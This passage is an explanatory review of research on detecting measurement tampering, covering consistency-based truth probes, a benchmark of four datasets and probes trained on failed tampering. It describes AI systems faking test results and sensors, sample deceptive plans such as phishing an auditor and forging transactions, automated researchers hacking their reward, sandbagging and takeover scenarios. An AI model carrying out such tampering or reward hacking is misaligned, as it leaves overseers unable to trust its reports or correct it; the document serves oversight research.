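*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method that searches a model's activations for a pattern that behaves like truth. A statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false, and the method assumes that few other features of a language model follow this rule.

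The method turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It runs both through the model and records the activations. It then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that a probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe outputs a probability p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts it to make the average of the following loss as small as possible:

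(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The squared difference is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term penalizes a probe that avoids contradictions by answering 0.5 to everything. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Neither term requires knowing the correct answers.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the rule does not single out truth. For any property *h* that is either 1 or 0 for each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, a probe with p⁺ = *h* and p⁻ = 1 − *h* has zero loss.

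"All the measurements are positive" is such a property. For the question "Is the diamond in the vault?", a probe that tracks the outcome and a probe that tracks the measurements would give these probabilities:

| Episode | Outcome probe: p⁺, p⁻ | Measurement probe: p⁺, p⁻ | Loss of either probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real positive | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| All measurements negative | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
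| Fake positive | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |

The measurement probe is wrong about the diamond in the last row, but its answers are consistent with each other. Successful tampering produces a false account of the world that is as consistent as a true one. Consistency therefore doesn't favor the outcome over the measurements, and the search may find whichever property is more prominent in the activations.

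The theorem only shows that such probes exist. The type of probe used in practice might be unable to represent them, or training might not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments. In one, they gave the language model Chinchilla film reviews and randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of them instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

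In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice and included her randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, which is close to finding a human simulator by accident. Two standard statistical methods that do not use the consistency loss also predicted Alice's opinion, so a better formula for consistency might not fix the problem.

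### Newer methods and tougher tests

Both lines of work have produced better numbers since then, but still no method that reliably finds the truth when something else is more prominent. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a whole set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. Their algorithm looks for labels that the model can predict from one another and that break few simple rules, such as that two different answers to a math problem cannot both be right. The score to maximize is

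U = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets how much predictability counts compared with consistency.

The new method was much more accurate than contrast-consistent search. It judged solutions to math problems with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for the older method and 78.1% for training on correct labels. On a test of common misconceptions, it reached 90.9%, compared with 63.0% and 92.0%. It also elicited better-than-human performance at predicting the gender of blog authors, with about 80% accuracy, while human annotators reached 60%.

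Wen and colleagues then designed a task to show the method's limits. They supposed someone prefers poems that mention the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model doesn't judge poems by whether they mention the sun. Measurement tampering could cause a worse failure than guessing. If a model has learned to predict measurements, labels for whether all the measurements are positive should be easy to predict from one another and free of contradictions, so they should also get a high score.

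*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of confusion directly. It covers methods that use no labels and methods that train on easy labelled examples, which resembles training on the trusted set. Fabien Roger, the first author of the tampering benchmark, worked on both this study and the one by Wen and colleagues.

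One test used statements by politicians and other public claims, with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. In another test, the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a math problem, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by over 10 percentage points. Tense is presumably less prominent to the model, and rewriting a solution in a different tense usually lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

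Rare failures were also hard to detect. The researchers tested how well each method ranked safe computer commands above malicious ones after training on data in which at least 99% of the commands were safe. No method trained on these data exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained on separate easy examples reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model. Easy examples can therefore be enough to train a probe, but an overseer might not know in advance for which models.

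Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, and some of their datasets are artificial, but they identify a serious practical problem. These methods are meant for cases where nobody has the correct labels, so a developer may not notice that a method has found the wrong property.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment from April 2026 that greatly improved weak-to-strong training. Two people spent seven days improving four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between a small chat model and a larger one. Nine copies of the AI model Claude then worked on the problem for another five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97%.

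The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain did not carry over to a production model. Anthropic's technical account reports that the AI researchers sometimes hacked the reward in ways nobody had anticipated. Because PGR is itself a measurement, a high PGR on one dataset may not reflect a real improvement.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has the weak supervisor criticize answers instead of labelling them, which is an easier task. Good critiques improved the stronger model, even when they gave only a general direction for revision. Misleading critiques could leave it worse off than no critique, so a misled supervisor is still a problem under this approach.

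### How many tasks the method covers

Even a perfect detector would help only with tasks that have suitable measurements. According to the blog post that accompanied the benchmark, detecting measurement tampering would solve average-case narrow ELK "in nearly all cases".

"Narrow" here means that the questions have clear answers in ordinary human terms. For example, if someone secretly swaps your chair for an identical one, it is plainly wrong to say that nothing happened to your chair. Christiano and colleagues leave out borderline cases, such as whether an artificial object with the right atoms counts as a strawberry. They think narrow answers might be enough to use powerful AI safely, because an AI that keeps people safe can let people settle the harder questions later. An "average-case" method does not have to work for every conceivable predictor.

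The claim also assumes that the outcome can be measured robustly as long as nobody tampers with the measurements. This condition makes the claim less surprising, and the disagreement is mostly about how many important tasks satisfy it.

A proposed example of a suitable task is running a power plant. The worst everyday failures would be concrete and show up quickly. For example, the AI might trade electricity instead of generating it, or hack the meters. Developers could measure fuel, output and money in many ways, and a detector would look for interference with those measurements.

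A reader objected that the AI might take over the world to keep the plant from being shut down, and that the plant's meters would not show the takeover. The authors replied that a gradual takeover would involve many actions with measurable effects near the plant. They accepted that an escape in only a few actions would be a different, high-stakes problem, since oversight that waits for an action's results cannot prevent a disaster the action has already caused.

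The paper makes an exception for some alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. An AI might have good intuitions about alignment that it cannot explain, and people might recognize good work only once the whole problem is solved. If so, there would be no short-term outcome to measure. The AI could then avoid doing good research without tampering with any measurement, so even a perfect tampering detector would not catch it.

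In his review, Oliver Daniels argued that developers cannot construct robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI systems to do. He thought the authors hadn't sufficiently justified their claim to the contrary, but he considered the problem important and the benchmark useful.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the benchmark's two lead authors, has a much broader idea of what counts as a measurement. Asked whether human or AI feedback would qualify, he imagined a person who examines an action along with predictions of anything people might later observe, including the results of tests they might run. An AI assistant helps the person understand the predictions and look for contradictions. This process would still miss harm that takes longer to appear than the predictions cover, and harm that people could never understand (his example is the torture of invisible fairies).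 He hopes detection would apply to harm that would normally be visible but that an AI could cover up.

This is a good answer to the objection that few outcomes are measurable, since people care about many things that they could in principle observe. It is a weaker answer to the demand for robust measurements, because a person who reads a vast number of predictions can make honest mistakes, which the original set-up was supposed to rule out. The observations may also lack the simple relationship between three checks on one diamond. Greenblatt had been asked whether the structure that makes tampering detection easier would survive if feedback counted as a measurement. He replied only that the method may need such consistency, or tampering that can fail. The more tasks the method covers, the less reason there is to expect it to be easier than ELK in general.

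Developers could also use the method without measuring the main task. In a conversation with the person who questioned Greenblatt, the researcher Erik Jenner discussed combining it with other forms of oversight. People and AI assistants would judge the work itself, while measurements would cover safety properties, such as whether the programs on the server that runs the model are intact. For alignment research, the method could catch an AI that altered its own server and hid the change, but it would not show whether the research was good.

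## The test datasets, the baselines and the score

Roger and colleagues wanted the tasks in their four datasets to meet three requirements: a language model could predict the measurements, a detector trained on the true outcomes would do well, and a model would have to work out the outcome to predict the measurements. They could check the first two requirements with experiments, but they had no simple test for the third.

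### Diamond in a vault

A generator makes the vault programs described earlier by filling gaps in code templates. The researchers wrote 29 easy templates and 76 hard ones, enough for thousands of different actions. With the easy templates, the checks are never positive once the diamond is gone. A hard template might replace Python's print function.

Each program combines one to four protector actions with three to five robber actions and one of four versions of the vault's own code. For variety, the generator sometimes puts an action inside an "if" statement or turns it into a comment, so that it never runs. Trusted programs use only easy actions, while untrusted programs use easy and hard ones. Running a program gives the measurements and the true label. The model reads the program without the printed results.

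The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs, half of them positive, and 20,000 untrusted programs, of which 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives. The researchers made eight versions of the dataset, each omitting a random quarter of the hard actions, to see how much a result depends on which ones are included.

### Generated stories

For this dataset, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit by a deadline. Each story describes the AI's plan but stops before the AI carries it out. GPT-4 then predicted what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, phoning the bank and reviewing the transactions. These three predictions are the measurements, and each is positive only if the auditor would see enough profit and nothing suspicious. The true label is GPT-4's answer to a direct question about whether the account would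 really contain the money.

In one fake positive, an AI has two months to make $5 billion and decides to fool the auditor instead. It plans to copy the bank's website, lure the auditor there by email, forge transactions and generate artificial voices for the invented customers. In one real positive, an AI called Argos plans to make $1 billion in two years from patents in quantum computing, genetics and renewable energy. The ground-truth labels in this dataset are GPT-4's assessments of fictional plans. GPT-4 labeled Argos's plan a success, which seems too optimistic.

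The trusted stories are in very simple English and have fewer plot elements than the untrusted ones. In the untrusted stories, the AI often earns its profit in ways that sound like tampering, such as hacking or forgery, so a detector cannot rely on suspicious words. In some of them, outsiders also try to convince the auditor that the AI has missed its target.

The dataset has three variants. In one, the trusted stories are no longer in simple English. An easier one leaves out the complications and treats any story without words such as "cheat", "phish" and "fake" as trusted. The last adds a passage to each story that says whether the auditor will find evidence of tampering.

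The paper's description of the main training set gives its size as 3,825 stories, but the list of training settings gives 2,544. About 11% of the stories are trusted, 16% are real positives and 13% are fake positives.

### Text properties

Here the input is a piece of text from the web and a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction gives a condition and one or more changes to make if the text meets it. The outcome is whether the text meets the last condition on the list. If it does, the rewritten text must include expressions of joy, confident predictions about the future and a disguised reference to a film.

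GPT-4 or its predecessor GPT-3.5 rewrote each text according to its list. GPT-4 then made the three measurements by checking whether the new version contained positive emotions, predictions and a film reference. It also provided the true label by judging whether the text met the last condition.

Tampering in this dataset means that earlier instructions on the list happen to produce the same effects as the last one. One fake positive is a patent text about a type of engine. It does not meet the last condition, which is that the text contains an example. But its technical tone triggers "hopeful and happy anticipation", its scientific language triggers a discussion of prediction markets, and its niche topic triggers a reference to an action film. All three checks are therefore positive.

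The researchers designed the task so that each measurement has to be faked separately. The imitations also differ slightly from the real changes (for example, happy anticipation rather than an expression of joy), so a model that predicts the rewritten text well should represent them differently. The task has 50 conditions and 77 changes, including five close imitations for each of the three real changes. Trusted lists never contain the imitations and use a separate group of conditions.

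Of the 5,313 training examples, 25% are trusted, 20% are real positives and only 2% (about 100) are fake positives, even though the researchers had roughly doubled the share of texts with tampering.

### Function correctness

The last dataset is closest to the everyday example of code and unit tests. Each input contains a Python function, a description of the programming problem it is meant to solve, and five to ten tests. Each test result is a measurement, and the outcome is whether the function is correct in general. Suppose the problem is to add two numbers, and the tests try 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. A function that returns twice the first number passes both tests but is wrong.

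Nearly 11,000 problems came from two public collections, and an AI wrote another 38,215 easier ones. The researchers needed the easier problems because even a model with 16 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) predicted the test results poorly when trained only on the human-written problems.

The correct functions are solutions from the public collections or, for the AI-written problems, programs by GPT-4. An AI also wrote faulty functions meant to fail some tests but not all. The researchers estimate that under 5% of GPT-4's solutions are wrong. The expected results for the AI-written tests also came from GPT-4's solutions, so a wrong solution would pass all of those tests and count as a real positive, although it is a fake one.

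The trusted set consists of functions with four lines or fewer. The researchers removed any wrong function of that length that passed at least one test, so the trusted set contains no misleading results. The training set has 113,560 examples, of which 10% are trusted. Among the untrusted examples, 40% are real positives, 5% are fake positives, 10% fail every test and 45% are wrong but pass some tests.

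For each dataset, the researchers used the smallest language model that could predict the measurements accurately. In this overview, the numbers of fake positives come from the percentages above:

| | Diamond | Stories | Text properties | Function correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 to 10 |
| Source of the true label | Running the program | GPT-4's answer | GPT-4's answer | How the function was written |
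| Training examples | 25,000 | 3,825 | 5,313 | 113,560 |
| Fake positives in training | 2,000 | About 500 | About 100 | About 5,100 |
| Fake positives in validation | 40% | 13% | 21% | 40% |
| Model | CodeGen, 350 million parameters | Pythia, 1.4 billion | MPT, 7 billion | CodeGen, 2 billion |

### Why the score ignores most episodes

The Real vs Fake AUROC compares only real positives with fake positives, so it leaves out every episode with a negative measurement. Roger and colleagues justify this by arguing that a rewarded AI has an incentive to make the measurements positive, so the dangerous mistake is to reward a fake positive. If correct code looks wrong and gets a low reward, the AI only has an incentive to write code that is correct and also looks correct.

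Including the other episodes would also make useless detectors look good. Suppose a detector for the vault gives a score of 1 if all measurements are positive and 0 otherwise. In the untrusted training data, 40% of programs are real positives and 10% are fake ones. If the diamond is gone in all the others, this detector ranks a random program that leaves the diamond in the vault above a random one that doesn't five times out of six, and ties them otherwise. Its AUROC over all episodes would be about 0.92, but its Real vs Fake AUROC is 0.5.

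The researchers score detectors on a separate validation set. In three of the datasets, this set has a much larger share of fake positives than the training data. The larger share makes the AUROC estimate more precise, but it doesn't make the test easier or harder, because the AUROC always compares one real positive with one fake positive. For text properties, 21% of the 1,475 validation examples are fakes, which is about 310, while the training share of 2% would give about 30. The stories are the exception, as their 675 validation examples have the same make-up as the training set and include only about 90 fakes.

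For the same reason, the score doesn't measure what share of warnings would be false alarms. Suppose a detector flags 90% of fake positives and 10% of real ones. If there is one fake for every four real positives, as in the untrusted vault programs, about 69% of the flagged episodes are fake. If there is one fake for every hundred real positives, only about 8% are, even though the AUROC is the same.

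The validation set for the vault leaves out programs in which the diamond is safe and all the checks are positive, but at least one check would have been positive even without the diamond. For example, the protector might replace the shine function with one that always returns 5, and the robber might take nothing. This program should get a high score from a detector that looks for the diamond but a low score from one that looks for tampering. Either detector could be used to remove the incentive to tamper, so the researchers did not want to penalise either of them. They kept such programs in the training set, and these programs make up half of all the data they generated.

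This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but the test is cleaner than real use would be. A reader asked whether an AI might tamper even while protecting the diamond, to make tampering harder to recognise. The researchers saw no clear incentive for this, because the AI would lose a reward it had earned if the detector mistook the episode for a fake positive.

### Three simple methods and a ceiling

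Any new detection method should at least do better than the simplest ones. In the three baselines, the model outputs a probability p₀ that all the measurements are positive. Let *a* be 1 if they are all positive and 0 otherwise. Training compares a predicted probability *p* with a label *t* (either 0 or 1) using the cross-entropy loss:

CE(p, t) = −[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)].

A prediction of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 if the label is 1, but 2.3 if the label is 0, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. In the formulas below, θ stands for the weights of the language model and φ for the weights of the probes attached to it.

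**Fine-tuning on the trusted set** adjusts the whole model using only trusted episodes:

choose θ and φ to minimise the average of CE(p₀, a) over the trusted set.

Here *a* always equals the outcome *y*, so all the labels are correct. The method works if the model learns to recognise the outcome and still does so on harder episodes. Roger and colleagues expect this when the two sets are not too different and when it is easier to compute the outcome than to compute whether all the measurements will be positive.

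**Fine-tuning on all the measurements** uses both sets. The model also outputs a probability pᵢ for each measurement mᵢ:

choose θ and φ to minimise the average of CE(p₀, a) + CE(p₁, m₁) + ... + CE(pₖ, mₖ) over both sets.

The researchers gave the average loss on the individual measurements a weight of 0.7 and the loss on p₀ a weight of 0.3. Their other probing methods build on the resulting measurement predictor. As a detector, it uses p₀ as the score, and it can only work if the model assigns a lower probability to positive measurements when the episode involves strange tricks. This baseline therefore depends on the predictor's mistakes, since a perfect predictor would give every real and fake positive a probability of 1 and have an AUROC of 0.5.

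**A probe on the trusted set** starts from that measurement predictor, keeps its weights fixed and trains only a new probe:

keep θ fixed and choose φ to minimise the average of CE(p₀, a) over the trusted set.

This is the simplest ELK strategy, with the probe as the reporter, so the probe may likewise learn to report the measurements instead of the outcome.

To see how much better a method could possibly do, the researchers also trained a detector on the true labels:

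keep θ fixed and choose φ to minimise the average of CE(p₀, y) over episodes with known outcomes.

These episodes include untrusted ones, so no real overseer could train this detector. For the vault, 40% of the detector's training programs are fake positives. The researchers also fine-tuned the whole model on true labels, but this gives a looser limit because the model might learn things that the measurement predictor never represented.

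On the stories, a probe trained on true labels was close to perfect, while probes trained on the trusted set had AUROCs well below 0.5. These probes separated real from fake positives but ranked them in the wrong order. A practitioner would have no labels to reveal this, so the probe could be worse than no detector. On function correctness, even training on true labels gave poor results, and none of the more advanced methods beat the baselines.

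The ceiling also depends on the training settings. On the vault data, a probe trained on true labels did better when the researchers made its training steps 16 times as large as usual, although this did not reduce its loss. The comparison slightly favours the methods the paper features, because the researchers used true labels from the untrusted data to decide which methods to include in the main part of the paper, though not to tune the training.

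### How well the models predict the measurements

A detector that relies on a measurement predictor needs a reasonably good one. Roger and colleagues measure this with an ordinary AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random positive measurement a higher score than a random negative one. They report it for individual measurements and for the joint prediction that all the measurements are positive. For two of the datasets, the paper's main table and its appendix disagree:

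| Dataset | Individual, main table | Joint, main table | Individual, appendix | Joint, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Stories | 0.92 | 0.91 | Not given | Not given |
| Text properties | 0.84 | 0.75 | Not given | Not given |
| Function correctness | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

Someone probably swapped the two labels in one of these places. A swap would explain almost all of the difference for the diamond data, but it would leave gaps of 0.02 and 0.04 for function correctness, so the figures may also come from different training runs. Either way, the models predict the measurements well for the diamond data and the stories, and much less well for the other two datasets.

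The model may predict the measurements well without following what happens in the vault. In one experiment, the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols, and common words in the templates, with random letters. The joint AUROC fell only from 0.96 to 0.94, and the detection methods did about as well as before. The researchers take this as a hint that the model mostly finds patterns in the data that have little to do with its knowledge of Python. These patterns might come from the templates, in which case a detector that works on the vault data might not work on code that people or AI systems write.

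### Which datasets have the right structure

Only two of the datasets clearly have both of the features that tampering detection relies on.

| Dataset | Does failed tampering leave evidence? | Do the measurements usually agree because of the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Yes, but less realistically | Yes |
| Stories | Yes | Yes |
| Text properties | No | Yes |
| Function correctness | No | Unclear |

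In the vault and the stories, innocent actions rarely or never make the measurements disagree. The stories are more realistic in this respect because the AI in them is trying to deceive someone.

Text properties can easily disagree by chance. If the engine patent had triggered only one of the three imitations, happy anticipation, the checks would have disagreed without anything resembling a failed attempt to deceive.

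The same problem is more obvious in function correctness. If the faulty addition function also had to add 1 and 2, it would return 2 and fail that test while passing the others. This is an ordinary bug, and 45% of the untrusted functions have mixed results of this kind, compared with 15% of the untrusted vault programs. The predictor may also succeed without working out the outcome, for instance by only looking for errors in the lines that each test runs.

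This makes it unclear whether the methods did poorly on these two datasets because of a real weakness or because the datasets do not resemble real tampering. The researchers consider function correctness the only dataset close to a problem that developers would soon face, and the vault the least realistic. So the evidence for detection comes mainly from artificial tasks with the right structure, which the most realistic task lacks.

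Even the function correctness dataset is unrealistic in one way, because the model's input includes the tests whose results it has to predict. In the stories and text properties datasets, the true label is GPT-4's answer to a direct question, so asking GPT-4 would solve them by construction. These two datasets are a useful test only if the detector has to work with a smaller model's activations.

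### Tampering without an incentive

Like the vault dataset, the other datasets contain no tampering that an AI learned from reward. The researchers wrote the imitations in the text properties dataset by hand. GPT-4 wrote the deceptive plans when prompted for an AI that misleads the auditor, and an AI also wrote the faulty functions on request.

A rewarded policy would produce different data, because it would repeat the tricks that work and fail less often as it improved. It would also have to understand its tricks well enough to carry them out, whereas a predictor trained on ready-made examples might only recognise them. Roger and colleagues therefore suggest building future benchmarks by training a policy with an incentive to tamper, then measuring whether a detector can stop the tampering without making the policy worse at its task.

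In his January 2025 review, Oliver Daniels welcomed the benchmark as a way to compare methods from different research areas but found some of the tasks especially convoluted. The criticism best fits the text properties dataset, which the paper itself calls "very artificial and convoluted". Its authors admit that they had trouble explaining part of the reasoning behind the dataset in person.

Daniels was also disappointed that so few people had used the benchmark. He counted two citations of the paper, more than a year after its release, and had seen no work on the forum LessWrong that used the datasets directly. He thought a conference submission, a formal definition of measurement tampering and simpler tasks would probably have helped.

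In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) tested a new method on the vault and the stories. They also repeated the strongest method from 2023, which reached an AUROC of 0.96 on the stories instead of the 0.86 originally reported. They suspect that random starting weights and the order of the training data produced a slightly different measurement predictor, but they do not rule out a more substantial cause. They warn against comparing their numbers directly with the earlier ones. If chance can make that much difference, a gap of a few hundredths between two methods on the stories is weak evidence that one is better.

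METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains records of prompted and unprompted behaviour by AI agents, which researchers can use to test monitors for misbehaviour. Unlike the 2023 datasets, it includes behaviour that nobody scripted. The task is related but different, because these monitors look for suspicious steps in a record, whereas a tampering detector has to work out the outcome when all the measurements agree and nobody can follow the steps. METR also cautions that the prompted examples are often obvious and that some sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) probably leaves no trace in the records. It considers a high score on the dataset neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

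## Probes trained on failed tampering

The overseer has no episodes labelled "successful tampering", but may have many in which tampering failed partway through. Probing for evidence of tampering, the most successful method in Roger and colleagues' benchmark paper, trains a probe on these failed attempts.

### What a failed attempt leaves behind

Suppose two cameras watch the diamond. If an AI lets the diamond be taken and hacks only one camera, one picture shows the diamond and the other shows an empty vault. If it hacks both but fakes the footage poorly, the footage looks wrong. In both cases, the overseer can tell that something interfered with the cameras.

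A failed honest attempt usually makes all the measurements negative, whereas failed tampering is more likely to make them contradict each other. For example, if the AI tries to lock the vault and the lock jams, the robber takes the diamond and both cameras show an empty vault.

Tampering that fully succeeds leaves no contradiction, so the premise is about what would have happened if the attempt had gone slightly worse. Roger and colleagues hope that any tampering strategy, if executed poorly, would be reasonably likely to leave evidence, though they are not sure this idea is fully coherent. A developer can't rerun events to see how successful tampering might have failed, but can inspect the measurement predictor. The method therefore needs the predictor to process successful tampering in much the same way as failed tampering.

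### Training the probe

The method has five steps:

1. Train the measurement predictor on the trusted and untrusted sets, then freeze its weights.
2. Give every trusted episode the label *z* = 1, whether its measurements are all positive or all negative.
3. Give every untrusted episode with inconsistent measurements the label *z* = 0, and set the rest of the untrusted set aside.
4. Train a new linear probe to predict *z* from the activations at the end of the input, where the model makes its joint prediction about all the measurements.
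5. Use the probe to score the untrusted episodes in which all the measurements are positive. A low score indicates tampering.

In the notation used for the baselines, with p₀ now the output of the new probe, step 4 is:

keep θ fixed and choose φ to minimise the average of CE(p₀, z) over the trusted set and the inconsistent untrusted episodes.

In the vault data, the probe trains on 5,000 trusted programs and 3,000 inconsistent ones. Its training data exclude the other 17,000 untrusted programs, which include all 8,000 real positives and all 2,000 fake ones. The trusted class includes both programs in which the diamond stayed in the vault and programs in which it didn't. If the diamond stayed in every trusted program, the probe could separate the classes by whether any measurement is negative, which would be useless for ranking episodes in which every measurement is positive.

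*z* can be computed from the measurements, so nobody has to label tampering by hand. The examples also come from the task the detector will be used on. Probes for detecting reward hacking often lack such examples. The main experiments in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) use probes trained on datasets from outside the target environment. The paper also includes a probe trained on the environment's own loophole, but a developer could train such a probe only after finding the loophole.

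### From half-failed to complete tampering

The probe learns from episodes with one or two false positives and then has to judge episodes with three. Several features would fit its training data equally well:

| Feature the probe could use | Trusted | Inconsistent | Real positive | Fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something faked a check | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The checks disagree | No | Yes | No | No |
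| The actions are of an unfamiliar kind | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A probe that used the first feature would have a Real vs Fake AUROC of 1, and one that used either of the others would have an AUROC of 0.5. The training labels don't determine which feature the probe uses, so this is the same problem as with the two reporters, but with different candidates.

A simple model shows how a probe trained on partial tampering could also detect complete tampering. Suppose the predictor's activations include three numbers, each of which is 1 if the program fakes the corresponding check and 0 otherwise. The probe might learn a weight of −4 for each number and a constant of 2, so that a low score indicates tampering. A program with no tricks then scores σ(2), or about 0.88, and a program with one trick scores σ(−2), or about 0.12. A program with all three tricks scores σ(−10), which is almost zero. The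 training data never includes all three tricks together, but their weights add, so a complete fake scores even lower than a partial one.

Now suppose the activations contain only one relevant number, which is 1 if the checks will disagree and 0 otherwise. The probe would learn to give a low score when this number is 1. The number is 0 for a complete fake, so the probe gives the fake the same high score as an honest program.

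A linear probe has some protection against this second case in the vault data. Each of the three measurements is positive in half of the trusted programs and, because the six mixed patterns are equally common, in half of the inconsistent ones. Any weighted sum of the measurements therefore has the same average in both classes, so a linear probe trained only on the predicted measurements would learn nothing. The probe can use disagreement between measurements only if the predictor already represents it as a separate feature.

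The method failed on the version of the stories with an added passage about the evidence the auditor will find. The passage apparently made it easy for the probe to learn to detect whether the overseer would find evidence, rather than whether there was any tampering. The researchers acknowledge that stating this outright is unrealistic, but a capable predictor might work out for itself whether an overseer would notice something, so better prediction could make the probe worse.

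On this version, training a whole model from scratch to recognise evidence of tampering worked much better, and some variants reached an AUROC of 0.9 to 0.95. Training the whole model after it had learned to predict the measurements did about as well as the probe. The researchers' explanation is that learning to predict measurements makes a model attend to whether evidence will appear.

### A probe for strangeness

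Dirtiness probing, a related method, does not need any inconsistent episodes. It trains a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, again on the frozen measurement predictor:

keep θ fixed and choose φ to minimise the average of CE(p₀, t) over the all-positive episodes in both sets,

where *t* is 1 if the episode is trusted and 0 if it is not. In the vault data, this means 2,500 trusted programs against 10,000 untrusted ones, of which 2,000 are fakes. The untrusted real positives and the fakes have the same label, so nothing in the training data asks the probe to separate them.

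The method assumes that fake positives differ more from the trusted episodes than real positives do, so the probe should be more confident that the fakes are untrusted. This works only if the trusted and untrusted classes overlap or the probe is more certain about some episodes than others. A probe that separated the two classes with complete confidence would give every untrusted positive a score of 0 and could not rank them.

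Roger and colleagues leave out episodes with negative measurements because those are unusual for reasons unrelated to tampering. They also suspect that the probe's location in the model matters, because the activations used for the joint prediction should mostly reflect unusual features that affect the measurements, rather than just any difference between the two sets, such as a story's writing style.

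This assumption can fail even when tampering leaves plenty of evidence. An AI might protect the diamond in a way no person has thought of, and the activations for that plan could be further from the trusted activations than those for a crude trick with a print function. But dirtiness probing could still work if tampering never partly fails, because it doesn't use contradictions between measurements.

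### Results on the four datasets

On the vault data, with the 350-million-parameter CodeGen model, the evidence probe had an AUROC of 0.93 and the dirtiness probe 0.91. Neither probe used any outcome labels for untrusted programs, yet both did much better than the simple baselines, which is the strongest result in the paper.

The paper is inconsistent about how close these scores are to the ceiling, which is the score of a probe trained on the true labels. Its results section says that no method comes close on the vault data, but its summary of the datasets says that four methods do, and its discussion says that they almost match the ceiling. Part of the disagreement may come from how the gap is measured. If the ceiling were 0.99, for example, the evidence probe's score of 0.93 would be only 0.06 lower, but it would misorder seven pairs in a hundred instead of one.

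Daniels and colleagues reran the experiment in 2025 with a measurement predictor they trained themselves, and the evidence probe scored 0.985 on the vault data, averaged over eight random seeds. (They give the earlier result as 0.95, slightly above the 0.93 in the original paper's appendix.) The maximum score is 1, so the probe in the rerun was close to the best possible score. A new predictor trained on the same kind of data could therefore remove most of the remaining errors, which matters more than whether the probe was close to the best possible score in 2023.

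The methods differ more clearly on the stories. The evidence probe did best, the dirtiness probe did somewhat worse, and the simple baselines were useless or misleading. The original paper's discussion groups the stories with the vault as a case where the methods almost match the ceiling. That claim fits the evidence probe's 0.96 from the rerun better than its original 0.86, which is well short of a nearly perfect ceiling.

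On text properties, both probes beat chance and the simple baselines, but the evidence probe was still far below the ceiling. It worked even though contradictory measurements in this dataset are not evidence of a failed attempt to deceive. This is probably because an inconsistent text typically contains one or two of the hand-written imitations, while a fake positive contains imitations of all three properties and the trusted lists contain none. The tricks in the vault follow the same pattern.

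Neither probe beat the simplest baselines on the function correctness dataset, where the class meant to represent tampering consists of about 46,000 functions with ordinary bugs. In principle this need not ruin the method, since a fake positive in this dataset is also a function with a bug that some input would reveal. Roger and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the models, which predicted both the test results and the true labels poorly. They were still surprised that the baselines did better than the probes under these conditions.

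### Other proportions, actions and models

A developer who uses such a detector will not know what share of the positives are fake. Roger and colleagues therefore varied the proportions of real and fake positives in the vault's training data, and both probes stayed accurate across the range. This result is more informative for the dirtiness probe, which trains directly on the mixture, than for the evidence probe, which trains on neither kind of episode and can be affected by the proportions only through the measurement predictor. When fakes were common relative to real positives, a method that first removes information about the measurements from the activations did better than both probes. The researchers suggest combining methods with different strengths, because a developer who doesn't know the proportion can't choose the best one.

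The researchers also tested the methods on tricks that neither the predictor nor the probe had seen in training, using the hard actions omitted from each version of the vault dataset. The methods did about as well on programs that used only these actions as on familiar programs. They might therefore help catch new kinds of tampering after training, although the researchers did not study this in detail. The same people wrote the familiar and omitted actions for the same three checks, so a trick invented by an AI could differ much more from the familiar ones.

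Using weaker models made more difference. The researchers repeated the vault experiments with three Pythia models, which had been trained on little code. The joint AUROC for predicting the measurements was 0.94, 0.89 and 0.87 for the models with 410, 160 and 70 million parameters, compared with 0.96 for CodeGen.

Detection declined more than prediction did. A probe trained on the true labels did much worse on these models, so less information about the diamond was available in a simple form, and all the methods scored lower. The results also varied widely depending on which actions were omitted, and a developer with one dataset and no true labels would be unable to tell whether their selection was a lucky one.

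Both probes also worked reasonably well on the stories when the trusted ones were not limited to simple English. On the version of the stories without the deliberate complications, they separated real from fake positives as well as the validation data could measure.

### Variants that did not help

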